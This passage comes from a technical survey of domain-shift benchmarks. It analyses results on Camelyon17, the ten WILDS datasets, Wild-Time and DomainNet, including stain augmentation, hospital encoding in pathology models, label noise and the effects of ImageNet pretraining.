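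The theorem for targeted augmentation requires nearly 30 training domains even with a single robust attribute, which is more than Camelyon17 has. The experiments also don't establish that preserving the signs of cancer stage matters on this dataset. Gao and colleagues tested the value of preserving robust features on wildlife photographs and bird recordings, but not on tissue. Randomising the habitat along with the rest of the background lowered scores by 1.8 points on the photographs and 4.1 points on the recordings.

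In stain colour jitter, a person specifies which changes are harmless. *ContriMix* (Nguyen, Juyal and colleagues, 2024) instead learns them from the images. A network separates each image into biological content and technical attributes, and combines the content of one image with the attributes of another to make new training examples. The method needs no hospital labels, but it assumes that the network can separate the two parts without altering the evidence of a tumour.

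More recent results suggest that the details of a stain method matter a great deal. *Physics-Grounded Adversarial Stain Augmentation with Calibrated Coverage Guarantees* (2026) compares several methods on the WILDS split, using a DenseNet-121 with random starting weights and five runs each:

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| The paper's method, which searches for stain changes that are hard for the model | 93.9 ± 1.6 |
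| Strong random stain jitter ($\sigma = 0.2$) | 88.4 ± 7.3 |
| Light random stain jitter ($\sigma = 0.05$) | 80.4 ± 6.6 |
| Macenko normalisation, which converts all images to a standard stain | 78.0 ± 14.7 |
| Another way of optimising the same stain changes as the paper's method | 71.4 ± 12.7 |
| DANN | 69.8 ± 4.1 |

Two of the methods optimise over the same set of stain changes, yet their scores differ by more than 22 points, so knowing that stain is the problem is not enough to ensure a high score. Light jitter scored 80.4%, ten points below what Gao and colleagues reported for jitter of similar strength. The spread in scores also makes the new method's 5.5-point lead over strong jitter uncertain. If the ± figures are standard deviations, that lead is only about 1.6 times its standard error.

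### Why ERM scores 70% in one study and 95% in another

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, kept the WILDS training and test split but reported 94.7% for ERM, 24 points more than Koh and colleagues. Both studies used the fourth hospital for model selection. They differed in several other respects:

| | Koh and colleagues | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-18 |
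| Starting weights | Random | Pretrained on ImageNet |
| Augmentation | No colour augmentation | A variant of the scheme in DomainBed |
| Hyperparameters | Grid of learning rates and weight penalties | 20 random choices, repeated three times |
| Reported score | Mean of ten runs with the same settings | Mean of the best result from each of three searches |
| Reported uncertainty | Standard deviation of 6.4 | Standard error of 0.1 |

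DomainBed is the software that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wrote for their comparison of methods. Its augmentation scheme includes random colour changes, so the variant may include them too.

The reported uncertainties measure different things. The figure of 0.1 describes how much the runs selected by three searches varied, so it gives little idea of how much ordinary runs vary. But selection alone can't explain a score of 94.7%. The best of 20 runs like those of Koh and colleagues would be expected to score only about 82%, even if it were chosen by its test score, which would be cheating.

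Colour augmentation is the cause with the best experimental support. Gao and colleagues showed that it can add 25 points when the network and starting weights stay the same. But their method was designed for stains, and the generic RandAugment added only 10 points, so the scheme Ye and colleagues used could have a much smaller effect.

The evidence for pretraining is suggestive but less direct. Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP, a large network pretrained on pictures and their captions. It reached 96.0% at the test hospital without stain jitter and 97.1% with it. Pretraining may therefore provide most of the benefit that jitter gives a network trained from scratch. But CLIP also has a different architecture from the DenseNet-121 and takes larger input images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. Giving the DenseNet-121 pretrained weights and changing nothing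 else would isolate it.

The choice of training algorithm has little effect on the score. Ye and colleagues tested 16 algorithms, and all scored between 91.2% and 95.5%. CORAL scored 94.2% in their study but 59.5% in the original WILDS comparison, where it was the weakest of four methods. Its scores in the two studies thus differed by 35 points, while the largest difference between algorithms within either study was 11 points. A Camelyon17 score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the starting weights and the augmentation used.

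Koh and colleagues anticipated this problem and planned two leaderboard tracks. One, for general-purpose algorithms, excludes colour-specific techniques and pretrained weights. The other allows both.

### Whether pathology models still encode the hospital

A network can score 96% on test patches and still be substantially affected by the change of hospital. The CLIP network without stain jitter misclassified 0.5% of ID validation patches and 4.0% of test patches, eight times the error rate. Some of the increase may come from overlap between the training and validation patches, which inflates the ID score.

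High accuracy at every hospital implies a limited kind of invariance. Suppose a classifier is right on 97% of tumour patches and 97% of normal patches wherever it is used. With balanced classes, a prediction of "tumour" is then correct 97% of the time at each hospital, so the prediction satisfies the definition of an invariant feature. The balance matters because if only one patch in 100 contained tumour, the same prediction would be correct about 25% of the time. Even with high accuracy at every hospital, the features inside the network may still reveal where a slide came from.

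Researchers have examined those features in pathology foundation models, large networks trained on many tissue images that others then adapt to particular tasks. De Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, evaluated ten of them and found that all strongly encoded the medical centre. The centre was easier to predict from the features than the tissue source or cancer type. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a paper on models for diagnosing prostate cancer, the centre could be predicted with 93% to 99% accuracy for all but one of the ten.

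A network can encode the hospital without using it, much as the networks trained on Waterbirds encoded more about the birds than they used. De Jong and colleagues therefore also analysed the errors of classifiers built on the features. When the classifiers confused one type of cancer with another, it was often because the image resembled images of the wrong type from the same centre. The information about the centre therefore did affect the predictions, at least in those tasks.

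They also introduced a robustness index, which measures how far biological features outweigh features of the centre. PathoROB, a later benchmark, uses such an index to examine which images a model represents as similar. The index is high when an image's nearest neighbours tend to share its tissue type rather than its hospital. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes PathoROB as covering 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres, with one of its three datasets drawn from the CAMELYON challenges. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that Kömen and colleagues evaluated 20 models and found scores from 0.463 to 0.877, where 1 would be full robustness. Models with more training data tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.69. Standardising the stains and correcting the features for differences between centres did not eliminate the loss of performance across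 centres.

Further training can reduce the hospital's influence. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports a higher PathoROB index for every model tested, with gains between 0.05 and 0.37. The largest gains were on the Camelyon data, and the fine-tuned models tended towards an index of about 0.9. The features' ability to separate biological classes changed comparatively little, although it fell slightly for every model on one of the other two datasets. Most of the hospital information that influenced these neighbourhoods was therefore unnecessary for recognising the tissue.

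The WILDS version of Camelyon17 is a poor test of whether a classifier would misuse such information. Each training hospital has equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, so knowing which hospital a patch came from doesn't help a classifier predict its label. A model can score well on this benchmark and still rely on the hospital when it does help predict the label in the training data, for example if a specialist cancer centre supplied most of the tumour slides and a general hospital most of the normal ones.

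## Location, time and users: the ten WILDS datasets

The other nine datasets in WILDS replace the change of hospital with a change of camera, country, year, customer or some other source of data. Koh and colleagues chose all ten by three criteria:

- an ordinary ERM model does substantially worse after the shift;
- the split and the metric match a situation that people in the field actually face;
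- the training data come from several labelled domains, which gives a method some chance of learning what varies between them.

### Shifts that did no harm

WILDS includes only datasets on which performance drops out of distribution, so ERM's worse out-of-distribution performance on all ten is expected. Koh and colleagues also describe several datasets they left out.

One dataset consists of records of about 500,000 pedestrians whom New York police stopped between 2009 and 2012 on suspicion of carrying a weapon. The task was to predict who had one. When the model's threshold was set to find 60% of all weapons, 36% of the white pedestrians it flagged had a weapon, compared with 13.5% of the Black pedestrians it flagged. A model trained only on stops of Black pedestrians did no better, at 13.1%, so a mismatch between training and test data can't explain the disparity. Koh and colleagues suspect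 that the records are noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing.

BDD100K is a collection of driving scenes. Koh and colleagues trained models to list the kinds of object in each picture and found no substantial drop in performance when the driver, weather, time or location changed. Earlier studies had found drops on the same data when models had to locate objects or trace their outlines. Whether a change in the images harms performance can therefore depend on the task.

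WILDS left out a genomics dataset for a different reason. Performance did drop on new cell types, but none of the models tested could fit all the cell types at once, even with training data from each.

### The ten datasets side by side

All scores in the table are for ERM. They are percentages except for PovertyMap, where they are correlations between predicted and actual wealth.

| Dataset and task | Domains | Examples | Test domains | Metric | ID comparison | ID | OOD |
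|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam: animal species in a photograph | 323 cameras | 203,029 | New | Macro F1 | Training cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17: tumour in a tissue patch | 5 hospitals | 455,954 | New | Average accuracy | Training hospitals | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| RxRx1: genetic treatment of cells | 51 laboratory batches | 125,510 | New | Average accuracy | Test batches mixed into training | 39.8 | 29.9 |
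| OGB-MolPCBA: results of 128 biochemical tests | 120,084 clusters of similar molecules | 437,929 | New | Average precision | Random split | 34.4 | 27.2 |
| GlobalWheat: position of wheat heads | 47 photography sessions | 6,515 | New | Detection accuracy, averaged over sessions | Test sessions mixed into training | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| CivilComments: toxic or not | 16 overlapping groups | 448,000 | Same groups | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy | 92.2 | 56.0 |
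| FMoW: land use in a satellite image | 16 years, 5 regions | 141,696 | New years, same regions | Worst-region accuracy | Later years mixed into training | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| PovertyMap: household wealth from a satellite image | 23 countries, urban and rural | 19,669 | New countries, urban and rural | Lower of the urban and rural correlations | Test countries mixed into training | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Amazon: star rating of a review | 3,920 users | 539,502 | New users | Accuracy for the user at the 10th percentile | Average accuracy | 71.9 | 53.8 |
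| Py150: next token in a Python file | 8,421 repositories | 150,000 files | New | Accuracy on class and method names | Training repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 |

Some of these counts differ within the WILDS paper. A summary figure lists 2,586 Amazon users, and the main text puts 5,008 in the training set alone, but the splits in the appendix add up to 3,920. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021), the paper on version 2.0, also gives 3,920. For FMoW, the summary figure lists all 523,846 satellite images in the original collection, but the WILDS splits use 141,696.

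### How the baseline changes the gap

When Koh and colleagues measure ID performance on held-out data from the training domains, they call the comparison train-to-train. When they mix test-domain data into the training set and keep the test examples fixed, they call it mixed-to-test. The choice can change the gap, as three of the datasets show:

| Dataset | Train-to-train gap | Mixed-to-test gap |
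|---|---|---|
| GlobalWheat | 77.1 − 51.2 = 25.9 | 63.3 − 49.6 = 13.7 |
| FMoW | 58.3 − 32.3 = 26.0 | 48.6 − 32.3 = 16.3 |
| PovertyMap | 0.57 − 0.45 = 0.12 | 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15 |

For the mixed-to-test comparison on wheat, half the images from each North American and Australian test session went into the training set and the other half formed the test set. The gap shrank by about half, so much of the original gap probably came from the test fields being harder. But the mixed model has to fit fields on several continents, and a model trained only on the test fields might score above the mixed model's 63.3%. The 13.7-point gap would then understate the effect of the shift.

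The gap also varied greatly between sessions. It was 1.2 points at Saskatoon, Canada, and 31.0 points in one session at Maricopa, Arizona. The Maricopa session was also difficult without the shift. Even the model trained on images from that session scored only 48.9% on it, because the photographs have strong contrast and leaves hide some of the wheat.

On PovertyMap the mixed-to-test gap is the larger one, so a train-to-train comparison doesn't always exaggerate the harm.

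The Amazon gap of 18.1 points is the difference between average accuracy and accuracy for the user at the 10th percentile. Each test user contributes only 75 reviews, so measured accuracy would be low for some users by chance. If the model's true accuracy were 71.9% for everyone, the measured accuracies would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.719 \times 0.281 / 75}$, or 5.2 points. Koh and colleagues calculate that the 10th percentile would then be 65.4%, so chance alone would produce 6.5 of the 18.1 points. Unfamiliar users have a smaller effect, since accuracy at the 10th percentile is 57.3% for users from the training set and 53.8% for new ones. Most of the gap therefore reflects differences among users, some of whom may write reviews that give little indication of their rating.

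### iWildCam: new cameras

Ecologists monitor wildlife with fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. They want to train a model on photographs from existing cameras and use it on new ones. Koh and colleagues randomly assigned 243 of the 323 cameras to training, 32 to validation and 48 to testing. They considered a train-to-train comparison adequate because, with so many cameras randomly assigned, the test cameras should be about as difficult as the training ones.

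Each camera in iWildCam has its own background, lighting, viewing angle and local animals. A model can therefore learn to associate a species with a particular scene, much as a Waterbirds model associates waterbirds with water. Species frequencies also change from camera to camera, so the dataset includes label shift.

There are 182 classes, one of which is "empty" and accounts for about a third of the images. A model could get a respectable accuracy from empty frames and common animals while missing every endangered species. The metric is therefore macro F1. For each class, it combines precision $P$ (the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct) and recall $R$ (the share of the class's images that the model finds):

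$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Macro F1 is the average of each class's F1 score, so a species with ten photographs counts as much as one with thousands. It fell from 47.0 on the training cameras to 31.0 on the test cameras, while accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%. Performance evidently fell most on the less common classes.

Macro F1 scores are hard to compare between test sets because each score averages only over the classes that occur in its set. A rare species may appear at the validation cameras but not at the test cameras, so the two scores can cover different species. ERM had a higher macro F1 on the validation cameras than on the test cameras (37.4 against 31.0), but its accuracy was lower (62.7% against 71.6%), partly because fewer of the validation images were empty.

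The labels are also imperfect. Some ecologists give every picture in a burst the same label, so an empty frame can be labelled with an animal that has already left. These errors limit the best possible score on both old and new cameras.

### FMoW: later years and the worst region

FMoW (Functional Map of the World) measures how well a model trained on satellite images from before 2013 classifies images from 2016 onwards into 62 categories of building or land use. Africa and Oceania have far fewer images than the other three regions, and the main metric is accuracy in the region where the model does worst.

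| ERM accuracy | Asia | Europe | Africa | Americas | Oceania |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images from before 2013 | 58.9% | 58.4% | 69.1% | 61.4% | 69.9% |
| Test images from 2016 onwards | 55.4% | 55.6% | 32.3% | 55.7% | 59.1% |

On images from before 2013, Africa was one of the two regions with the highest accuracy. On the later images, its accuracy fell by 37 points, while no other region lost more than 11. Average accuracy fell only from 59.7% to 53.0%, which gives little indication of the drop in Africa. Comparing regions without also changing the year would not have revealed it either.

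A shortage of training images can't be the whole explanation, since Oceania also has few and was the best region in both periods. Koh and colleagues point to label shift, because African images show far more single residential units and fewer recreational facilities than images from elsewhere. But this can't explain why the model did well on African images from before 2013, unless the mix of labels within Africa also changed over time. They also considered a new satellite sensor introduced in 2014 as a possible cause, but found that accuracy fell gradually rather than suddenly.

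Replacing half the training images with images from 2013 to 2018 raised worst-region accuracy from 32.3% to 48.6% without enlarging the training set. Recent labelled images could help such a model more than a better training algorithm would.

### CivilComments: mentions of identity

CivilComments consists of comments on news articles. At least ten people judged each comment, and the majority vote decided whether it counted as toxic. Classifiers trained on such data can learn to treat any mention of some groups as a sign of toxicity. The benchmark considers eight identities that a comment may mention: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White.

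Each identity gives two groups, one of toxic comments and one of non-toxic comments. Separating the labels matters because a model could be equally accurate on comments about two identities while wrongly flagging harmless comments about one and missing abuse of the other. The 16 groups overlap because a comment can mention several identities, and many comments belong to no group.

ERM averaged 92.2%, but its worst-group accuracy was 56.0%. Group DRO reached 70.0%, which makes CivilComments the only WILDS dataset on which it clearly beat ERM. A comparison with simpler ways of rebalancing the data puts this success in perspective:

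| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Toxic and non-toxic comments sampled equally often | 89.8% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO on toxic and non-toxic comments | 90.2% | 69.1% |
| Equal sampling of four groups (label, and whether the comment mentions Black identity) | 89.2% | 66.2% |
| Group DRO on the same four groups | 89.9% | 70.0% |

Toxic comments are a minority, and ERM was worse at recognising them in general. Sampling toxic and non-toxic comments equally, without any information about identities, recovered 13 of the 14 points that Group DRO gained. The remaining 0.8 points are less than one standard error of the difference over five runs. CORAL and IRM also beat ERM, with 65.6% and 66.3%, but Koh and colleagues built both on top of equal sampling from the four groups, which scored 66.2% by itself.

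When Group DRO balanced only toxic and non-toxic comments, the model still wrongly flagged about 28% of non-toxic comments that mentioned Black identity, compared with 7% of those that mentioned Christians. Some of this difference may come from disagreement among the people who labelled the comments. Koh and colleagues could not determine how much, because some groups were too small to train a model on their comments alone.

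### ERM and its competitors

The other nine datasets test on new domains. ERM had the highest score on eight of them, though on GlobalWheat its only competitor was Group DRO, because CORAL and IRM don't transfer easily to object detection. The exception was iWildCam, where CORAL scored 32.8 and ERM 31.0. Many of the differences were small, but IRM scored far below ERM on two datasets, with 15.1 on iWildCam and 8.2% accuracy on RxRx1, where ERM reached 29.9%.

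The comparison somewhat favours ERM because Koh and colleagues generally chose settings such as the learning rate for ERM and reused them for the other methods, tuning only the penalty weight for CORAL and IRM. But on most datasets this search picked the smallest weight available, which made the methods as similar to ERM as the search allowed. Enforcing invariance more strongly evidently didn't help on the validation domains.

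A smaller gap between ID and OOD scores is not necessarily an improvement. On Py150, IRM fell 3.0 points on new code repositories, from 67.3% to 64.3%, while ERM fell 7.5 points, from 75.4% to 67.9%. ERM still scored higher on the new code.

On the six WILDS datasets where Koh and colleagues compared model selection methods, validation on new domains led to test scores equal to or higher than those from validation on held-out data from the training domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found the training-domain data to be the better guide. Koh and colleagues suggest that the difference may be because WILDS datasets tend to have many more domains. That explanation fits poorly with Camelyon17, which has only five hospitals but showed by far the largest benefit from validation on new domains, 4.5 points. However, Camelyon17 scores vary so much between runs that the benefit may be partly chance.

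The baseline networks include ResNet-50 for photographs and DistilBERT, a small language model, for text, so their scores don't show how much accuracy a large pretrained model of 2026 would lose under the same shifts. Large pretrained models are also harder to test fairly. For Py150, Koh and colleagues put every repository their code model had seen in pretraining into the training set, which kept those repositories out of the test data. This is difficult to do for a model pretrained on most public code.

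### What unlabelled data added

Labels are often the most expensive part of a dataset. Hundreds of thousands of wildlife cameras are active around the world, for example, but experts have labelled pictures from only a small fraction of them. Sagawa and colleagues therefore collected 14.5 million unlabelled examples for WILDS 2.0, including 819,120 photographs from 3,215 additional wildlife cameras. Depending on the dataset, the unlabelled examples come from the training, validation or test domains, or from extra domains with no labels. They don't overlap with the labelled test examples, but a method that uses unlabelled data from the test domains does domain adaptation rather than domain generalisation.

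Two of the datasets, Py150 and RxRx1, received no unlabelled data. Py150's task is code completion, where the next token is the label, so unlabelled code doesn't exist. Unlabelled images are not usually available for the RxRx1 task.

Sagawa and colleagues tested three kinds of method. The first kind makes the features look alike across domains, as CORAL does. In self-training, a model predicts labels for the new examples and then learns from its own predictions. In self-supervised pretraining, the model first learns from a task that needs no labels, such as filling in missing words.

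Many of these methods did no better than training on the labelled data alone, and the only clear successes were on Camelyon17 and FMoW. Those successes relied heavily on data augmentation, which is well developed for classifying images but less so for text and molecules. The same methods failed on PovertyMap and GlobalWheat, the two image datasets where the model predicts something other than a category. One reason is that self-training usually keeps the model's most confident predictions, and a model that predicts a single number for wealth has no obvious measure of confidence. Further pretraining on unlabelled reviews and comments didn't help, although it had in earlier work on language models.

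All three kinds of method had done well on shifts such as from photographs to sketches or from handwritten digits to street signs. Their mixed results on WILDS support Koh and colleagues' doubt that success on one kind of shift carries over to another.

### Change over time

FMoW is the only WILDS dataset that makes change over time a central part of the test. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) built a whole benchmark around it, *Wild-Time*, with six prediction tasks on five datasets. They chose datasets in which performance drops gradually, so the benchmark has the same selection effect as WILDS. In the main test, a model trains on data up to a certain date and is tested on what comes after. In the yearbook task, for example, it trains on portraits of American high-school students from before 1970 and is tested on later ones.

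| Task | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Gender from a yearbook portrait | 98.0% | 79.5% |
| Land use from a satellite image (FMoW) | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Return to hospital within 15 days | 73.0% | 61.3% |
| Death in hospital (area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well the model ranks patients by risk) | 90.9% | 72.9% |
| Topic of a news article from its headline | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| Research field of a preprint from its title | 53.8% | 45.9% |

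The paper's abstract reports an average drop of 20%, but the drop in these scores averages 11.5 points, or about 15% of the in-distribution score. The satellite task shows the smallest drop. Unlike the WILDS version, it includes training images up to 2015 and reports accuracy by year rather than by region, so its results can't be used to tell whether the problem in Africa remains.

The preprint task probably includes concept shift, where the correct label for similar words changes over time. Titles about attacks on neural networks used to indicate a paper on computer security, but later became common in machine learning. A model can't learn the new label from old data, however much there is. In the yearbook portrait task, accuracy was higher for students from 1991 to 1996 than for those from 1981 to 1986, so more distant years are not always harder.

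The invariance methods IRM, CORAL and Group DRO need separate domains, but time has no natural boundaries, so Yao and colleagues treated overlapping periods as domains. Ten years of data with a three-year window would give eight domains. None of the 13 methods they tested beat ERM consistently. All three invariance methods scored higher than ERM at predicting deaths in hospital, with CORAL five points ahead, but ERM's scores had a standard deviation of nine points over only three runs. On preprint titles, the three methods scored 4 to 10 points below ERM.

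Methods that train on one period after another did best on the preprint titles, scoring just over 50% compared with ERM's 45.9%. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the greater influence of the most recent data. On the satellite images, however, the same methods scored about 44% and ERM scored 54.1%, so favouring recent data helps only when that data is more useful than the older data.

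## Visual style: DomainNet's six domains and 345 categories

DomainNet's six domains are clipart, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs (which the dataset calls "real") and sketches. The 345 categories include bathtubs, zebras, hurricanes and the Eiffel Tower.

### A dataset built for adaptation

Peng and colleagues made DomainNet for domain adaptation from several sources, with labelled images in five styles and unlabelled images in the sixth. They downloaded 1.2 million search results to cover every domain except the quick drawings. Twenty annotators spent about 2,500 hours checking these images, two to each image, and Peng and colleagues kept only the 35% that both accepted. For the quick drawings, they joined recorded pen positions into smooth lines and took 500 drawings for each category.

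Their own method tries to make the network's features look alike in all styles. Let $X_i$ be the features of images from source $i$, $X_T$ those of images from the target style, and $N$ the number of sources. The method adds this distance to the training loss:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{2}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|\mathbb{E}(X_i^k)-\mathbb{E}(X_T^k)\big\|_2+\binom{N}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\big\|\mathbb{E}(X_i^k)-\mathbb{E}(X_j^k)\big\|_2\right)$$

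With $k=1$ it compares the average features, and with $k=2$ it compares the averages of their squares. The first term inside the brackets pulls each source towards the target, which requires target images but no labels for them. The second pulls the sources towards each other and needs no target images.

Training on the five labelled styles without any alignment gave an average accuracy of 32.9%. Aligning only the sources with each other raised it to 34.4%, aligning only the sources with the target raised it to 39.7%, and the full method reached 42.6%. Most of the gain therefore came from using target-style images during training, which domain generalisation doesn't allow. DomainNet scores for domain adaptation and domain generalisation are therefore not comparable, even when the papers describe the same split of five training styles and one test style.

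Alignment lowered accuracy on the quick drawings, from 13.3% without it to 6.3% with the full method. Matching overall statistics doesn't determine which category each drawing belongs to, so drawings of one object can end up close to photographs of another.

### Testing on one style at a time

In domain generalisation, researchers use DomainNet for leave-one-domain-out testing. They hide each domain in turn, train on the other five, and report the average of the six accuracies on the hidden domains. (One of the model selection rules described earlier has almost the same name, but it leaves out training domains in order to choose settings.)

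The table shows the accuracy that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz obtained with ERM and an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50. For comparison, it gives the accuracy that Peng and colleagues obtained by training a ResNet-101 on labelled images from the test domain. The last column is the first accuracy divided by the second.

| Test domain | Images per category | Trained on the other five domains | Trained on the test domain | Ratio |
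|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 141 | 58.4% | 69.3% | 84% |
| Infographics | 154 | 19.2% | 34.5% | 56% |
| Paintings | 219 | 46.3% | 66.3% | 70% |
| Quick drawings | 500 | 12.8% | 66.8% | 19% |
| Photographs | 508 | 60.6% | 80.1% | 76% |
| Sketches | 204 | 49.7% | 60.7% | 82% |
| Average | 288 | 41.2% | 63.0% | 65% |

The two studies used different networks and training schedules, so the ratios are rough. Still, the ratios differ enough to show that infographics and quick drawings have low scores for different reasons.

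Infographics are difficult even for a network trained on them. The object is often one small picture among text and charts. Clipart has slightly fewer training images per category, yet the network trained on it scored twice as high, so a shortage of images can't be the main reason. More than half of the errors on infographics would probably remain even if the change of style did no harm.

A network trained on quick drawings can recognise most others like them, scoring 66.8%. Peng and colleagues attribute DomainNet's difficulty mainly to its many categories, and show that accuracy in moving from paintings to photographs drops as the number of categories grows from 20 to 345. But the network trained on quick drawings had to choose between the same 345 categories, so their number can't explain a score of 12.8%. Most of the loss in this domain comes from the change of style.

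Accuracy also depends on how similar the training and test styles are. Peng and colleagues trained a ResNet-152 on one style at a time, and it recognised 12.5% of the quick drawings after training on sketches, 12.2% after clipart and only 6.2% after photographs. Quick drawings have no texture or shading, and people may draw an object using conventions that don't closely resemble it. A network can learn these conventions from other drawings but not from photographs. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask why anyone should expect a network to classify cartoons when it has seen only photorealistic images, and how one could find the best accuracy achievable without data from the test domain. Training on the test domain gives only a loose upper limit on that accuracy, because the network then learns from data it would not otherwise have.

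The average of 41.2% describes none of the six domains well. Without infographics and quick drawings, it would be 53.8%. Six more points on quick drawings would increase correct answers there by almost half but raise the average by only one point, the same as six more points on photographs. A small difference between two methods' averages can also hide opposite differences in individual domains. CORAL averaged 41.8%, 0.6 points more than ERM, but it was 1.7 points ahead on infographics and 0.4 points behind on photographs.

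Group DRO averaged only 33.7%. It gives most weight to the training domain with the highest loss, which is probably infographics whenever they are in the training set. Training would then focus largely on images that are hard for any network. The results by domain fit this explanation. Group DRO was 9 to 11 points behind ERM on clipart, paintings, photographs and sketches, but only 2 points behind when infographics were held out for testing. The evidence is weak, though, because all methods scored so low on infographics that there was little room for a larger difference.

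### Uneven categories and doubtful labels

DomainNet's domains differ in how common each category is (label shift) as well as in visual style. Only the quick drawings have equal numbers of images in each category. In the counts that Peng and colleagues list, "square" has 727 sketches but 98 photographs, and "dresser" has 13 sketches but 234 photographs. Adjusted for the sizes of the two domains, squares are about 18 times as common among the sketches as among the photographs, and dressers about one-seventh as common. A model trained on the photographs could therefore lose accuracy on sketches partly because it predicts "dresser" too often and "square" too rarely.

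Some categories also overlap. "Cake" and "birthday cake" are separate labels, as are "bus" and "school bus", and "cup", "mug" and "coffee cup". The search words determined the label, so similar pictures of a cup could have entered the dataset under any of the last three names. Their relative frequencies vary greatly between styles:

| Domain | Coffee cup | Cup | Mug | Share labelled "coffee cup" |
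|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 357 | 128 | 168 | 55% |
| Photographs | 643 | 406 | 598 | 39% |
| Paintings | 185 | 582 | 500 | 15% |
| Sketches | 33 | 396 | 186 | 5% |

For a picture that fits all three descriptions, "coffee cup" is a good guess in clipart but a poor one in sketches. The probability of a label given the object shown therefore differs between domains, so DomainNet has a small amount of concept shift, although researchers usually treat it as having none. No method could reach 100% accuracy on such images. Having two annotators check each picture doesn't fix this, because both can correctly agree that it shows a cup.

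A search phrase can also be ambiguous. "Nail" has 838 images in the painting domain, nearly four times the average, and a search for "nail painting" is likely to return painted fingernails along with works of art.

Some images are in the wrong domain. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues labelled 1,000 images from each of DomainNet's domains and from several ImageNet-based test sets. They distinguished natural images, which keep fine texture, from renditions such as sketches and paintings, where the texture is flat or simplified. In DomainNet's photograph, clipart, painting and infographic domains, at least 5% of the images were of the opposite type. A photograph filed under "painting" is easy to classify for a model trained on photographs, so such errors can make a model look more robust to style than it is.

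To correct for this, Mayilvahanan and colleagues used an automatic classifier to remove images of the wrong or an ambiguous type from the test sets. On renditions, cleaning lowered the average accuracy of a model trained only on natural images from 22.0% to 17.8%, but a model trained on a mixture of styles lost only 1.1 points. We would expect this if stray photographs had been helping the first model. The comparison is not exact, because cleaning may also have removed harder or easier examples of particular categories.

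### What ImageNet pretraining contributes

Most networks tested on DomainNet were pretrained on ImageNet, whose images are almost all photographs. Even when photographs are the held-out domain, pretraining has therefore included many labelled photographs of many kinds of everyday object, but hardly any quick drawings.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, tested how much this matters by comparing two ways of using a pretrained ResNet-50. Linear probing trains only the last layer on the training domains and leaves the ImageNet features in the earlier layers unchanged, while fine-tuning trains the whole network. If the ability to handle a new style came mainly from the training domains, fine-tuning should do better.

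On PACS, the smaller dataset of styles, fine-tuning reached 77.1% accuracy on sketches, while linear probing reached 45.9%. On photographs the two methods were nearly equal, with 97.4% for fine-tuning and 97.7% for linear probing. On OfficeHome, which shows household and office objects in four styles, linear probing averaged 67.9% and fine-tuning 65.5%. When Yu and colleagues froze one, two or three of the network's four blocks of layers, accuracy on DomainNet's photographs rose with each additional frozen block. In most cases, linear probing did better relative to fine-tuning the more closely the test domain resembled ImageNet.

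Yu and colleagues conclude that information about the test domain leaks in through pretraining. Their experiments support the slightly weaker claim that pretrained features contribute more than training on the other domains does when the test domain resembles ImageNet. Earlier theoretical work cited in the paper shows that fine-tuning can also damage good features, so its disadvantage could arise even if no test image appeared in ImageNet. Either way, a method could rise in the rankings by preserving pretrained features better, without learning more from the differences between domains.

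They recommend training from scratch or starting from self-supervised pretraining, which uses ImageNet's pictures without their labels. With self-supervised features, fine-tuning again beat linear probing, which they take as a sign of less leakage. But these networks were still trained on over a million photographs. Linear probing may also do worse because self-supervised features don't separate the categories as neatly, so its weaker results don't prove that the leakage is gone.

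They also recommend testing each model on several unseen domains. For DomainNet, they train on four domains and test on the other two. The table compares average accuracy on the old leaderboard with results under the new rules. MoCo-v2 and MoCo-v3 are self-supervised pretraining methods, and ViT-B/16 is a newer type of network. SWAD searches for flat minima, solutions where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss, and Fishr learns features that are invariant across domains.

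| Method | Old rules, ResNet-50 | New rules, ResNet-50 with MoCo-v2 | New rules, ViT-B/16 with MoCo-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 40.9% | 39.3% | 47.4% |
| SWAD | 46.5% | 42.9% | 49.6% |
| CORAL | 41.5% | 41.2% | 47.5% |
| Fishr | 41.7% | 39.3% | 47.2% |
| IRM | 33.9% | 39.1% | 47.3% |
| Group DRO | 33.3% | 36.3% | 44.9% |

SWAD was best in every column, but its lead over ERM shrank from 5.6 points to 2.2 with the newer network. Changing the network helped ERM much more than changing the method did. Fishr's small advantage over ERM disappeared under the new rules.

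ERM's accuracy on DomainNet fell by only 1.6 points when it was trained without ImageNet's labels and with one fewer training domain. It fell by 9.2 points on the much smaller OfficeHome, where the number of training domains stayed the same. DomainNet may be large enough for a network to learn much of what it needs from the dataset. However, Yu and colleagues also trained for 15,000 steps on DomainNet instead of the usual 5,000, because the training loss was still falling. The longer training may have offset part of the drop in accuracy. It may also explain why IRM, which was seven points behind ERM under the old rules, almost caught up. If so, IRM's poor DomainNet results in earlier comparisons are weaker evidence about invariance than they seem.

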